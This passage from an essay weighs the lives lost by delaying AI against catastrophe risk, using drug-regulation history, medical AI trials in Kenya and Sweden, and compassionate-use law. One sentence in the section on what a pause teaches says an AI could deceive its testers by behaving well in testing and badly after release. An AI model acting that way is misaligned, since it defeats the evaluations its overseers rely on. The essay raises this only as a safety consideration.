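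AI might also shorten the wait for clinical trials. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) suggests that AI could match patients to trials by reading their health records, which would save staff a lot of work. It also argues more generally that AI speeds up a field most where researchers can check results automatically. By that argument, AI would speed up medicine, where people have to take a drug to test it, less than theoretical computer science, where a program can verify a proof.

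A cautious person could therefore accept that AI will soon be a far better scientist than any human and still choose a mid-range estimate of how long cures would be delayed. If AI made the entire path from idea to patient twice as fast, delaying AI by a year would delay cures by six months.

### After the HIV drugs worked

In 1996, doctors reported that combinations of three drugs could stop HIV from destroying the immune system. The American death rate from HIV fell by almost half the following year. But the drugs cost more than $10,000 a year per patient, and at the end of 2003 only about 100,000 people in sub-Saharan Africa were taking them. That was about 2% of those who needed them, according to the World Health Organization. Coverage didn't reach half until about 2010.

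The United Nations AIDS programme (UNAIDS) estimates that AIDS killed more than a million people a year in the region for most of that time, which comes to roughly ten million deaths in the decade after the drugs first worked. Faster delivery could not have saved all of them, because many didn't know they were infected or lived far from a clinic. In *Estimating the Lost Benefits of Antiretroviral Drug Use in South Africa*, Chigwedere and colleagues (2008) calculated that South Africa lost more than 330,000 lives between 2000 and 2005 because its government, whose president doubted that HIV causes AIDS, did not provide the drugs as quickly as was feasible.

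The wait ended mainly because the price fell and rich countries paid. In 2001 the Indian manufacturer Cipla offered the three drugs for $350 a year. The Global Fund, which pools money from governments and other donors, began making grants in 2002, and the United States launched a large programme, PEPFAR, in 2003. Better technology also helped, since a single pill combining all three drugs was much easier to hand out and take.

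If the drugs had arrived in 1997 instead of 1996, many more Americans would have died. In Zambia the delay might have made little difference, if the date on which people got the drugs depended on when foreign governments agreed to pay for them. But the campaign for cheaper drugs could begin only once the drugs existed. If a later discovery had also delayed the campaign, the price cuts and the funding by a year, Zambians would have lost a year of treatment too, though later than Americans did. So slow delivery makes a delay in invention less harmful to the poor only to the extent that money or politics, rather than the date of invention, determines when they get treatment.

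*Speeding Access to Vaccines and Medicines in Low- and Middle-Income Countries* (Ahonkhai et al., 2016) found that a new product typically took four to seven years to go from its first application for approval, usually in a rich country, to approval in sub-Saharan Africa. Even after approval, clinics may not be able to afford it.

Recent experience is more encouraging. In June 2025, American regulators approved lenacapavir, an injection that prevents HIV infection for six months at a time. Eswatini and Zambia received their first doses that November because donors had arranged the purchase in advance. But progress in delivery can easily be reversed. After the United States froze much of its foreign aid in January 2025, clinics in several African countries cut back their HIV services or closed.

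Amodei writes that it would be "a terrible moral failure" if AI enriched the developed world and did little for the developing world. He guesses that perhaps half of AI's health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within five to ten years. That would be faster than HIV drugs, which took about 14 years to reach half of the people in Africa who needed them. Some treatments are easier to spread, though. A malaria vaccine that people needed only once would take far less organizing than treating every infection, and scientists might be able to wipe out the mosquitoes instead. Smallpox is gone even from the poorest countries. Amodei also notes that drugs generally come into use once developed, as HIV drugs eventually did, though only after millions of people had died.

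### Money and power, or expertise

The HIV story supports a broader objection to the idea that faster AI would help the worst off. Many poor people die of diseases that doctors already know how to prevent or cure, such as malaria, pneumonia and diarrhea. The world also grows enough food for everyone. The poor go without treatment and food because they lack money and political power, and superintelligence would belong to companies and governments that could have helped them already. On this view, superintelligence might extend rich people's lives by a century before it brought a reliable supply of antibiotics to a village in Niger.

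This objection is strong when it concerns new drugs. It also weakens the prioritarian argument for speed, because giving extra weight to the poor matters little if the gains go first to people who are already rich. But it assumes the poor already have medical knowledge, and often they don't. A cure for pneumonia doesn't help a child whose clinic mistakes the illness for a cold. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, report that sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 doctors per 1,000 people, compared with 3.9 in the mostly rich countries of the OECD. They also cite an estimate that, in low- and middle-income countries, 60% of the deaths that health care could prevent are of people who reached the health system but received inadequate care.

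If AI makes expertise cheap, it should help most where experts are scarcest. A Swedish mammography trial gives some reason to think it can. In the full results (Gommers et al., *The Lancet*, January 2026), radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for pairs of radiologists without it. Women in the AI group had 12% fewer cancers diagnosed between screenings, though that difference could be due to chance. The trial hasn't shown that AI reduces deaths. An earlier finding, that AI cut the work of reading the scans by 44%, may matter more for a country with very few radiologists. But Sweden has mammography machines, surgeons and cancer drugs, and a woman whose country lacks them gains little from an earlier diagnosis.

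### A second opinion for four cents

A trial in Kenya comes closer to testing the argument. Penda Health runs clinics in and around Nairobi where most patients see a clinical officer, who has a three-year diploma rather than a medical degree. Agweyu and colleagues randomly assigned 103 of these officers, at 16 clinics, to work with or without an AI system that read their notes during a visit and warned them of possible mistakes. The system marked each warning green, yellow or red, depending on how serious the problem seemed.

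One officer, Njeri, credited the AI with helping her recognize a child's illness that she said she would otherwise have missed. "That child would have just gone home," she said (Michigan Public, 2026). She referred him to a specialist, who confirmed the diagnosis and started treatment. The child may still need surgery.

The overall results were less dramatic. Among 9,691 patients enrolled between April and July 2025, experts judged that treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% with AI and 2.0% without it. After adjusting for differences between clinics and between officers, the researchers estimated that AI lowered the odds of failure by 23%, but the true effect could plausibly have been anything from a 45% reduction to an 8% increase. Their best estimate was five fewer failures per 1,000 patients. The AI cost four cents per patient, so if that estimate is right, preventing a failure costs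 about $8, not counting computers and staff.

Experts who reviewed 2,000 visits were more likely to find the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when the officer had used AI. But the officers with AI were no better at prescribing antibiotics correctly or at diagnosing high blood pressure and malnutrition, and they identified slightly fewer people as being at risk of diabetes.

Part of the explanation is that officers often didn't take the advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 cases in which the AI gave a red warning, and judged the advice at least mostly safe and appropriate in 92% of them. The officers followed it fully in only 20% of the cases and partly in another 57%. The experts thought 72% of the officers' decisions about whether to follow it were unjustified. Officers would not necessarily follow a more intelligent AI more often, since the advice was already good.

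The trial doesn't rule out larger benefits elsewhere. Only six patients died during the study, most patients were adults under 56, and 98% would have been fine without AI, so there was little room for improvement. A clinic with sicker patients might gain much more, but it might also have no electronic records for the AI to read, no reliable electricity, and no specialist to refer a child like Njeri's patient to.

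AI is spreading more slowly in poor countries than in rich ones. Microsoft estimated in *Global AI Adoption in 2025* that about 25% of working-age people in the richer countries used AI in the second half of 2025, compared with 14% in the rest of the world. According to the International Telecommunication Union, only about a quarter of people in low-income countries were online. A tool like Penda's partly avoids this problem because only the clinic needs a connection.

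The Kenyan officers used GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. A slowdown in frontier development wouldn't take that model away from them, and people could bring it to thousands of other clinics without waiting for superintelligence. They could also distribute more malaria nets and antibiotics now. Delaying AI by a year would do little harm to patients who die because nobody gives them a treatment that already exists, unless the delayed AI would find much better ways to deliver it or make their countries rich enough to pay for it.

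Amodei hopes for both. In what he calls a dream scenario, poor countries would grow by 20% a year, half from AI helping their governments make better economic decisions and half from the spread of new technology. Sub-Saharan Africa would then reach China's present income per person within five to ten years. He is less confident of this than of his medical predictions, since intelligence can't solve corruption and weak institutions as readily as problems in biology. But if he is right, a year's delay would harm the woman in Niger far more than the chain of medical links suggests. At 20% growth, an economy doubles in just under four years, and a year's delay would leave it about a sixth poorer at every later date until growth slowed.

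## What drug-approval delays show

Governments were deciding how long patients should wait for new medicines long before anyone proposed slowing AI, and economists have tried to count the people those decisions harmed. A drug regulator can err by approving a drug that is harmful or useless (a Type I error) or by holding back one that works (a Type II error). Both errors can kill people, but the deaths look very different.

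When a drug causes an unusual injury, doctors notice, journalists interview the victims, and politicians ask officials why they approved the drug. The people who die waiting for a good drug that arrives two years late die of the illness they already had, so their families have no reason to blame the regulator. FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015) places these people in "an invisible graveyard" and argues that officials therefore have an incentive to delay. The Mercatus Center also thinks fear of blame has made the FDA too cautious. Both organizations favor free markets, but the incentive they describe exists regardless of one's views on markets.

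### Thalidomide and the drug lag

Thalidomide did more than any other drug to make regulators afraid of approving a harmful one. It was a sedative that doctors in Europe and elsewhere gave to pregnant women for morning sickness, and it left more than 10,000 babies with severe deformities. In the United States, FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey kept asking the company seeking approval for better evidence that the drug was safe. While the company was still trying to satisfy her, doctors in Germany and Australia discovered that the drug was causing the deformities. Thalidomide never went on sale in America as a sedative, and President Kennedy gave Kelsey a medal.

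In 1962 Congress passed a law requiring companies to prove that a new drug was effective as well as safe before selling it. The law was a slightly odd response to thalidomide, since that drug's problem was safety and Kelsey had stopped it under the old law. Developing a drug soon became much slower and more expensive. According to a paper from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, developing one cost about $24 million by 1976, 10 to 20 times as much as in the early 1960s, and took most of a decade instead of a couple of years. Many new drugs reached patients in Britain well before patients in the United States, a delay critics called the "drug lag".

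Their best-known example was beta-blockers, which slow the heart. In a Norwegian trial published in 1981, 98 of the 945 heart attack survivors who took the beta-blocker timolol died, compared with 152 of the 939 who took a placebo. The FDA approved timolol for such patients later that year. Louis Lasagna, a clinical pharmacologist, reportedly estimated that a seven-year delay had caused as many as 119,000 American deaths, or 17,000 a year.

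That estimate is almost certainly too high. It assumes the FDA should have known the answer years before the Norwegian trial. American doctors could also already prescribe propranolol, an older beta-blocker the FDA had approved for another heart condition in the 1960s. Practolol, a British beta-blocker that some critics wanted Americans to have, turned out to damage some patients' eyes and abdominal lining, and Britain took it off general sale in the mid-1970s. But even a tenth of Lasagna's figure would be about 12,000 deaths, and hardly anyone outside medicine has heard of them.

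### Drugs that never appeared

In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman tried to measure the cost of the 1962 law. He used the size of the drug market before the law to predict how many new drugs companies would have introduced without it, and compared that with the number they did introduce. Companies introduced an average of 42 drugs with new active ingredients a year from 1951 to 1962, and 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. According to Reason's *Spotlight* (1976), Peltzman found that the law had not lowered the proportion of new drugs that didn't work, and that it cost patients a net $300–400 million a year in preventable sickness and death. An essay on the Cato Institute's website describes policy experts' reception of this and similar studies as "exceedingly chilly".

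Some of the criticism was fair. *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (McGuire, Nelson and Spavins, 1975) challenged the study in the journal that had published it. One difficulty is that other things besides the law changed in 1962. Thalidomide had frightened companies and doctors, and researchers may have been running out of easy discoveries. Drug research also became less productive in Britain, though the drop was smaller, which suggests that the American law explains only part of the American decline.

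Peltzman's evidence on useless drugs is weaker. He reasoned that if a drug didn't work, doctors would find out and prescribe it less, so he looked at how sales of new drugs changed over time. But doctors can be wrong about a drug for years. In the 1980s many of them gave encainide and flecainide to people whose hearts beat irregularly after a heart attack. Irregular beats were a warning sign of sudden death, and the drugs suppressed them, so it seemed obvious that the drugs would save lives.

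The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, or CAST, tested this on about 1,500 patients whose irregular beats had already been suppressed by one of the drugs. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients taking the drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 taking a placebo, so the drugs had more than doubled the death rate. Individual doctors were unlikely to notice, because heart attack survivors often die anyway. The victims of a bad drug can therefore be as hard to see as the victims of a delay, and only a trial can reveal the harm.

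### Faster reviews and rofecoxib

In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees to pay for more reviewers, in return for meeting review deadlines. This was a useful test of speed because the standard of proof officially stayed the same. Tomas Philipson and three other economists (2008) used drug sales, review times and withdrawals to estimate that patients gained the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life from getting drugs sooner. To estimate the greatest harm faster review could have done, they counted the harm from drugs that companies later withdrew for safety reasons, which came to about 56,000 years. Philipson and Sun valued the combined gain to patients and companies at $18–31 billion and the loss of safety at no more than $5.6–16.6 billion.

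On these figures, faster review was clearly worthwhile. But the upper limit on the harm looks too low given the case of rofecoxib, an arthritis painkiller that Merck sold as Vioxx. The FDA approved it in May 1999 after a six-month review. In 2000, a trial with about 8,000 patients found roughly four times as many heart attacks with rofecoxib as with an older painkiller. Merck suggested that the older drug had protected people's hearts, and kept selling rofecoxib until September 2004. That month, a placebo-controlled trial showed that the drug nearly doubled the risk of heart attacks, strokes and similar events.

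David Graham, a scientist at the FDA, and his colleagues estimated that rofecoxib caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. If 30% of the lower number died and each lost only five years, this one drug would have taken 132,000 years of life. That is more than twice the supposed upper limit and nearly as much as the lowest estimate of patients' total gain from faster approval.

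The faster review doesn't deserve all the blame for this. Before the fees, reviews often took more than two years, so without them the FDA might still have been deciding when the alarming trial finished in 2000. But it might well have approved the drug anyway, since the agency let Merck keep selling it for four years after seeing those results.

Rofecoxib was not worth its risks because patients had so little to gain from it. It was easier on the stomach than older painkillers but no better at relieving pain, so patients waiting for it could take an older drug in the meantime. People waiting for a new pancreatic cancer drug usually have no such alternative.

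### How strict to be about each disease

Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, calculate how strong the evidence for a drug should be, depending on the disease it treats. The usual standard allows a 2.5% chance that a useless drug will pass a trial by luck, whether the drug is for diabetes or terminal cancer. They think this standard is too lenient for some diseases and far too strict for others.

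A working paper, Montazerhodjat and Lo's *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (2015), sets out the method. It begins with the severity of a disease, on a scale from 0 to 1:

severity = (deaths + years lived with disability) / (deaths + people living with the disease)

All the figures are for one year in the United States, adjusted for age. A year with an illness counts as a fraction of a year lost, such as 0.519 for terminal cancer without medication. Severity measures what each patient loses if the regulator rejects a drug that works. Approving a useless drug with side effects does each patient an estimated 0.07 of harm on the same scale, based on the harm medical treatment does in general.

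The trial gives each drug a score that compares the patients who took it with those who didn't. Useless drugs score 0 on average, and drugs that work have an average score of d, which is higher in larger trials. The regulator should approve any drug that scores above

cutoff = d/2 − ln(R)/d

where R is the harm of rejecting a good drug divided by the harm of approving a useless one. If the two errors are equally bad, R is 1, its logarithm is 0, and the best cutoff is halfway between the average scores. The worse it is to miss a good drug, the lower the cutoff should be.

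For pancreatic cancer, R is 0.71/0.07, or about 10, and d is 2.8 in a trial of the best size. The cutoff is then 1.4 − 0.8, or 0.6, compared with the conventional 1.96. A useless drug would exceed 0.6 about 28% of the time.

The calculation also includes the trial's size, because recruiting more patients makes everyone else wait longer. Montazerhodjat and Lo assume that each extra patient per group adds harm equal to 0.004% of the harm of never having the drug. The total becomes substantial in a large trial of a drug for a deadly disease.

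| Disease | Severity | Best chance of approving a useless drug | Best number of patients in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% | 1,027 |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% | 1,300 |
| Alzheimer's disease | 0.18 | 5.1% | 1,845 |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 1.3% | 2,387 |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% | 2,414 |

The 2019 version gives a range of 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer.

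Suppose companies test 100 drugs for pancreatic cancer and half of them work. A conventional trial that detects 90% of the good drugs would approve 45 of them, along with one useless drug. The looser standard, with its 28% chance of approving a useless drug, would approve 49 good drugs and 14 useless ones. Missing a good drug is ten times as bad as approving a useless one, so the four extra good drugs are well worth the 13 extra useless ones.

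None of this requires giving extra weight to the worst off. People with pancreatic cancer get a looser approval standard simply because they lose so much by waiting. Prioritarian weights would hardly change the result, because approving a useless drug and withholding a useful one both harm people with the same cancer, so the extra weight would apply to both errors.

The calculation depends heavily on how many drugs work. Montazerhodjat and Lo assume that half do. If 60% did, the optimal chance of approving an ineffective drug for pancreatic cancer would rise from 27.9% to 51.2%. A figure of 30% may be closer to the truth, given how many drugs fail their final trials. The same formulas then give about 11%, which is still more than four times the usual standard.

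A looser standard might also change which drugs companies test. If a trial costs $100 million and a useless drug has a 28% chance of passing, testing it is profitable on average if approval would bring in more than about $360 million. If the chance of passing is 2.5%, approval would have to bring in more than $4 billion. *Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science* (2023) therefore proposes setting the threshold at roughly the cost of the trial divided by four times the revenue from approval, so that at most a quarter of approved drugs would be useless. For a $100 million trial and $1 billion in revenue, the threshold would be 2.5%. A desperate patient has good reason to want a looser standard, but she would be worse off if it attracted enough worthless drugs.

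### One trial instead of two

American policy has recently become looser, though mostly for other patients. In February 2026, *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*, by senior FDA officials Prasad and Makary (2026), announced that the agency would normally require one main trial with supporting evidence instead of two trials. They acknowledge that a second trial cuts an inert drug's chance of passing from 250 in 10,000 to 6 in 10,000. But they argue that scientists now understand much better how drugs work, and that a second trial can cost $30–150 million and take years. Their example is imatinib, a leukemia drug that the FDA approved in 2001 based on its effect on blood counts and that later visibly reduced deaths. CAST is a counterexample, since encainide and flecainide affected the heartbeat as doctors intended but increased deaths.

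AJMC points out that the change mainly affects common diseases, because the FDA was already approving many drugs for cancers and rare diseases after one trial. For diabetes, the calculation allows a 1.3% chance of approving a useless drug. Requiring one trial allows a 2.5% chance, about twice that, while requiring two allowed only 0.06%, which was about 20 times stricter than necessary. The new default is therefore a reasonable change for diabetes, but it does much less for people with pancreatic cancer, for whom even one conventional trial is too strict.

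It also partly confirms what the FDA was already doing. Kaplan (2026) examined approvals from 2016 to 2024 in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* and found that since 2017 they had most often been supported by a single study. Kaplan worries that the evidence for safety and effectiveness may be getting weaker.

Former FDA officials objected to how the agency had made and announced the change (Al-Faruque (2026), *Experts react to FDA’s shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs*). Makary has since resigned as commissioner, and the agency is on its second acting head since then (Gardner (2026), *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner*). But the agency has kept the policy since he left. King & Spalding's *FDA Signals Greater Flexibility for Single-Trial Drug Approvals* (2026) describes draft guidance from June on when one trial is enough. In October,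 the FDA announced a plan for more flexible reviews of drugs for rare diseases (Jensen (2026), *FDA ‘reset’ continues with new plan for reviewing rare disease drugs*).

The agency hasn't simply become more permissive, though. A July statement in the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) criticized it for demanding a new trial of a gene therapy for Huntington's disease, contrary to its own earlier advice. Huntington's destroys the brain over many years and has no cure. If the therapy works, the delay harms some of the people waiting for that trial.

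### How a bad AI differs from a bad drug

An AI catastrophe would kill people who had never used AI, whereas rofecoxib harmed people who took it. Merck could also eventually stop selling rofecoxib, but nobody could withdraw the AI after a catastrophe.

This greatly affects how strict the standard should be. On the earlier estimates, delaying a safe superintelligence for a year would result in between 250,000 and 36 million deaths, while launching a deadly one would kill 8.2 billion people. The launch would be between about 230 and 33,000 times as bad as the year's delay, even if only people now alive count. For pancreatic cancer, by contrast, the delay does more harm. A regulator who used Montazerhodjat and Lo's method would therefore demand much stronger evidence that superintelligence was safe than for any drug in their table. The gap narrows as the delay gets longer. At the high estimate,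 a ten-year delay would result in 360 million deaths.

Drug regulation is a much better model for the medical AI that hospitals already use. A regulator can test software that reads mammograms, watch how it performs and order hospitals to switch it off, and the software's mistakes affect only the women whose scans it reads. Regulators could reasonably accept weaker evidence for such software where there are no radiologists than where there are plenty.

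### What anyone learns by waiting

Before a drug trial starts, statisticians can calculate how likely it is to detect an effect of a given size. A conventional trial with 1,345 patients in each group has a 90% chance of detecting an effect of the size Montazerhodjat and Lo assume. Nobody can make a similar calculation for a year's pause in AI development. Researchers might learn how to control superintelligence, or they might spend the year studying models that turn out to be a poor guide to it. A drug also works the same way during a trial as afterwards, whereas an AI that can deceive its testers might behave well during testing and badly after release.

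A pause in which nobody learns anything is hard to justify to the people who die during it, unless it makes a catastrophe less likely in some other way. But launching superintelligence to see what it does is no substitute for a trial. CAST compared patients on the drugs with patients on a placebo, and it ended before most of either group had died, whereas a launch would have no control group because it would involve all of humanity.

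Kelsey's delay was also useful partly because other countries hadn't waited. The evidence against thalidomide came from babies born abroad, and for years American regulators could see how new drugs affected British patients before deciding whether to approve them. A country that pauses AI can learn from smaller accidents elsewhere, like the swarm attack that helped change Amodei's mind, but it can't safely wait to see what happens when another country launches superintelligence, because a catastrophe there would kill its own people too.

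For the same reason, a successful slowdown would be hard to recognize. Everyone could see what Kelsey had prevented because it happened in Europe. If slowing AI prevented a catastrophe, the people it saved would be as hard to identify as the people who died waiting for a cure. FDA officials are blamed for bad drugs and don't share in the profits from good ones, whereas AI companies profit from speed and might leave no one alive to blame them after a catastrophe. The FDA's record therefore doesn't show that AI developers are too cautious.

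Still, the history of drug approval shows that waiting can do harm, so a delay can't be defended as harmless. It also suggests that the evidence a government demands should depend on how much people lose by waiting. A model that designs cancer drugs should then face a lower standard than one that writes advertisements. But a single frontier model may do both, which would make separate standards hard to apply.

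## What compassionate use shows about consent to risk

Under compassionate use, also called expanded access, regulators let doctors give an unapproved treatment to a seriously ill patient who has no good alternative and can't join a trial. A dying patient who wants superintelligence sooner might say she is asking for the same thing, since she understands the danger and would rather face it than wait.

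### Why a dying person may choose differently

In the United States, the doctor first asks the company that makes the drug. If the company agrees, the doctor applies to the FDA and usually to an ethics board, and the patient signs a consent form. From 2019 to 2023, the FDA approved 17,806 of 17,964 requests for single patients, according to FactCheck.org's *No Evidence for Trump’s Right to Try Claim*. Companies refuse far more often, sometimes because they have little of the drug to spare.

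The case for allowing this is partly arithmetic. Suppose a drug against ageing might immediately kill whoever takes it, but gives anyone who survives the first dose a 5% chance of 30 more years. A woman with two years left raises her life expectancy by taking it if the risk of immediate death is below 43%. For a healthy man with 60 years left, the limit is 2.4%. At a risk of 20%, taking the drug would be sensible for her but reckless for him. They don't have to agree, because each can decide individually whether to take it.

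### Drugs into bodies

AIDS activists turned this argument into policy. In 1986, researchers stopped the first large trial of AZT early because 19 of the 137 patients on a placebo had died, compared with one of the 145 on AZT. Many people with AIDS concluded that they could die waiting for the next drug to go through the usual trials. In October 1988, more than a thousand protesters from ACT UP and other groups gathered at the FDA's headquarters, and later that month the agency published rules to make drugs for life-threatening diseases available sooner. From 1989, people who couldn't join the trials of another drug, ddI, could get it outside them, and more than 20,000 did.

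Some activists later had second thoughts. The Concorde trial, with about 1,700 people who had HIV but no symptoms, found that those who started AZT at once lived no longer than those who waited until they became ill. In 1994 the Treatment Action Group, which had split from ACT UP, urged the FDA not to approve the drug saquinavir early and asked for a much larger trial to find out whether it kept people alive. This angered other activists, who still thought dying people should decide for themselves, but the Treatment Action Group had noticed that people can't decide well about a drug when nobody knows what it does.

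### A right to take any risk?

Abigail Burroughs, a 21-year-old student, died of cancer in 2001 after failing to get an experimental drug that her doctor thought might help. Her father founded the Abigail Alliance, which asked the FDA to let companies sell drugs to dying patients after phase 1 trials, which usually involve only 20 to 80 people. The FDA refused, and the Alliance sued, arguing that the Constitution protected a dying patient's access to such drugs. An appeals court panel ruled two to one for the Alliance in 2006, but the full court reversed that decision eight to two the next year.

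In *Abigail Alliance for Better Access to Developmental Drugs v. von Eschenbach*, Griffith (2007) wrote for the majority and applied the test that a fundamental right must be deeply rooted in the nation's history. The Alliance pointed out that before 1962 the government had not required proof that drugs worked. Griffith answered that American governments had been regulating drugs since 1736 and had long tried to keep unsafe ones from patients, and that a drug that has only completed phase 1 hasn't been proven safe.

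The Alliance also appealed to the law of self-defense and to the rule against preventing a rescue. Griffith replied that both cover only what is reasonable or necessary to protect someone, and that most experimental drugs turn out to help nobody. The court would not create a right "to assume any level of risk", and told the Alliance to take its case to Congress and the FDA.

Judge Judith Rogers, dissenting, thought the majority had confused what is necessary with what is sufficient. Braking is necessary when a car is speeding toward a cliff, even though nobody can know whether it will be enough to stop the car in time. Rogers thought patients had a right to try to save their own lives, and that the FDA should have to show a compelling reason for stopping them. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2008.

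The dissent is more persuasive as a moral argument because the majority's argument is mostly about history, and what Virginia did in 1736 doesn't affect the 43% limit for the woman with two years left.

### Twenty-one drugs

Congress sided with the Alliance in 2018 when it passed the Right to Try Act. Under the law, patients with life-threatening diseases don't need the FDA's permission to take a drug that has passed phase 1, provided they have run out of approved treatments and can't join a trial. President Trump has said repeatedly that the law saved thousands of lives, but his staff gave FactCheck.org no evidence for this. The FDA's *Right to Try Annual Reporting Summary* lists 12 drugs that patients used under the law from 2018 to 2022, 4 in 2023 and 5 in 2024. The agency doesn't publish the number of patients.

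Few people use the law because it removed only the need for the FDA's permission, which patients nearly always got. They still need the company's permission. Jeffrey Singer of the Cato Institute, who supported the law, now says it failed, although he thinks it made more people aware of expanded access.

More recent federal changes have been modest. In November 2025 the FDA issued final guidance answering common questions about expanded access, according to PolicyRisk's *FDA Updates Rules for Accessing Trial Drugs in Crises* (2025). Montana went much further that year by agreeing to license clinics that sell drugs as soon as they complete phase 1 trials, including to people who aren't dying. That abandons the original argument for compassionate use, that dying patients have little to lose.

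### What patients choose in surveys

The best-known evidence that gravely ill people welcome risk comes from Lakdawalla, Romley and colleagues (2012), in *How Cancer Patients Value Hope*. They asked 150 cancer patients to choose between two hypothetical treatments with similar average survival: a "safe bet" that gave everyone the same amount of time, and a "hopeful gamble" with some chance of much longer survival. Seventy-seven percent preferred the gamble.

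Accounts of the odds differ. According to Healio's *Survey* (2012), 83% of the patients considering breast cancer chose a 10% chance of living at least four years over a guaranteed 18 months, and about 70% of those considering melanoma chose a 20% chance of at least four and a half years over a guaranteed two. The USC Schaeffer Center's *Innovation in Cost Cutting Measures* (2026) describes a simpler choice between a guaranteed 18 months and an even chance of three extra years or none.

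The drug company Bristol-Myers Squibb paid for the study. Diane Meier, who directed a center for palliative care, told Healio that this made the conclusions suspect, and that patients who properly understand the risks of treatment rarely take such gambles. A later survey found the same pattern, though less strongly. In *Incorporating risk preferences of patients in the valuation of immune checkpoint inhibitors* (Zaim, Redekop and Uyl-de Groot, 2023), 65.5% of 84 lung cancer patients preferred the treatment with variable survival, compared with 40.8% of 96 physicians.

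Patients become more cautious when losing the gamble means dying very soon. In *Quantifying Value of Hope*, Reed, Yang and colleagues gave 200 people with current or past cancer a series of choices between treatments. On average, participants liked a 5% or 10% chance of surviving ten years, even when the treatment's average survival stayed the same. They disliked a 20% chance, because the other 80% of patients would then die sooner. If average survival was two years, that 80% would live only about a month, and participants rarely chose that option, according to ISPOR's *How Much Is Hope Worth?*. A 2008 study by van der Pol and Ruggeri found that people tended to avoid gambles with a risk of immediate death but to seek risk in other gambles about health, according to Healthcare Economist's *Measuring risk preferences over health states* (2022).

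A failed launch of superintelligence is much more like the gambles these people avoided. So we can't use the 77% figure to estimate how many patients would want a launch, even if we consider only their own lives.

Sick people seem to accept more risk than healthy people. *Therapy Preferences in Melanoma Treatment* reports that 24% of melanoma patients would accept a treatment with side effects for a 1% chance of living longer, compared with 10% of healthy people and 7% of physicians. Most of the patients still refused. *Risk Preferences Over Health* (Mulligan, Baid and colleagues, 2024) found that people in a national American sample sought risk when their health was below about 0.49 on a scale from 0 to 1, and were most cautious in perfect health. Each person can decide whether to take a drug based on their own attitude to risk, but the sick and the healthy have to take the same gamble on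 superintelligence.

### Thirty thousand transplants

Even a treatment that each patient chooses can harm other patients. In the late 1980s, American doctors began treating breast cancer with chemotherapy strong enough to destroy the bone marrow, then returning marrow they had removed beforehand. In early studies, about one in five women with advanced cancer survived for several years without a relapse (ACCC's *NCI's Initiatives to Save the Breast Cancer ABMT Trials*), but the doctors had selected these women carefully, and they might have done unusually well with ordinary treatment too.

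Desperate women fought for transplants, and in 1993 a California jury ordered an insurer to pay $89 million to the family of a patient whose transplant it had refused to cover. Some states also made insurers cover the treatment. Once women could get a transplant without joining a trial, few wanted to risk being assigned to ordinary chemotherapy. Enrolling about 1,000 women in two trials took seven years instead of the expected three, according to Testing Treatments' *The struggle for unbiased evidence*. Women had to sign a form to join, saying that nobody knew whether transplants were any better, while enthusiastic doctors outside the trials might tell patients that a transplant could save their lives.

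When several trials reported in 1999, only one, from South Africa, found a clear benefit, and its lead researcher soon admitted misconduct. An analysis of 15 trials in women with high-risk early cancer later found that transplants delayed relapse but did not help women live longer (*A Review of Allogeneic Hematopoietic Stem Cell Transplantation in Metastatic Breast Cancer*). By then some 30,000 women had received the treatment (CancerNetwork). As many as 5 in 100 patients died from it (Testing Treatments' *Bone marrow transplantation*), which would be up to 1,500 women.

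Those women had agreed to a transplant, though often on bad information, but women who fell ill later had not agreed to wait four more years for an answer. The later patients' complaint is fairly weak against any one earlier patient, since nobody has a duty to take part in research. It is stronger against the lawmakers and doctors who made transplants routine before anyone had tested them properly. Expanded access guards against this problem by letting the FDA refuse requests that would interfere with a trial. The transplants didn't need the FDA's permission because they used drugs it had already approved.

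### A pig's heart and everyone else

Compassionate use can occasionally put other people's lives in danger, which is a different kind of harm from delaying an answer. In January 2022, surgeons in Maryland transplanted a heart from a genetically modified pig into David Bennett, who was dying of heart failure and couldn't get a human heart. He lived for two months, and doctors found a pig virus in the heart. That virus isn't known to infect human cells, but another might adapt to a patient's body and spread to other people. American guidelines therefore ask recipients of animal organs to accept lifelong monitoring and never give blood.

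Bennett could consent to the risk to himself, but not to the risk his operation posed to his nurses or to strangers. The operation was acceptable because the risk to others was very small and his doctors took precautions against it. If it had carried a 5% chance of a plague that killed everyone, his consent could not have made it acceptable.

An early launch of superintelligence is like that second operation. The patient who wants the launch doesn't wrong anyone by wanting it, since the company would be the one imposing the risk. But her consent allows the company to endanger only her.

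The law on which Rogers relied has the same limit. A 1609 case cited in the dissent allowed people on a boat in danger to throw someone else's goods overboard to save the passengers' lives, but not to throw a passenger overboard. Self-defense lets a victim fight an attacker, even at great risk to herself, but it doesn't generally entitle her to endanger a crowd of bystanders. Rogers defended autonomy "where one's own life is at stake", but an AI launch risks everyone else's life too.

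### If the sick must pay for everyone's safety

Supporters of speed can reply that the patient hasn't agreed to give up her chance of a cure for a healthy neighbor's safety either.

This is true, so consent can't settle how fast to develop AI. The two of them can each get what they want when they disagree about a drug, but a disagreement about an AI launch leaves one of them subject to the other's choice, which could kill them. We therefore have to compare their complaints again.

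But the reply doesn't restore the argument from compassionate use. When the FDA keeps a drug from a dying woman, it is partly protecting her from her own decision, which Rogers called "a dangerous brand of paternalism". A government that slows AI is protecting other people from a risk she would like them to share. John Stuart Mill held in *On Liberty* (1859) that the government may use force to prevent harm to others, but not to make adults act for their own good. Someone who agrees with Mill could think both that the Alliance should have won its case and that AI should be slowed.

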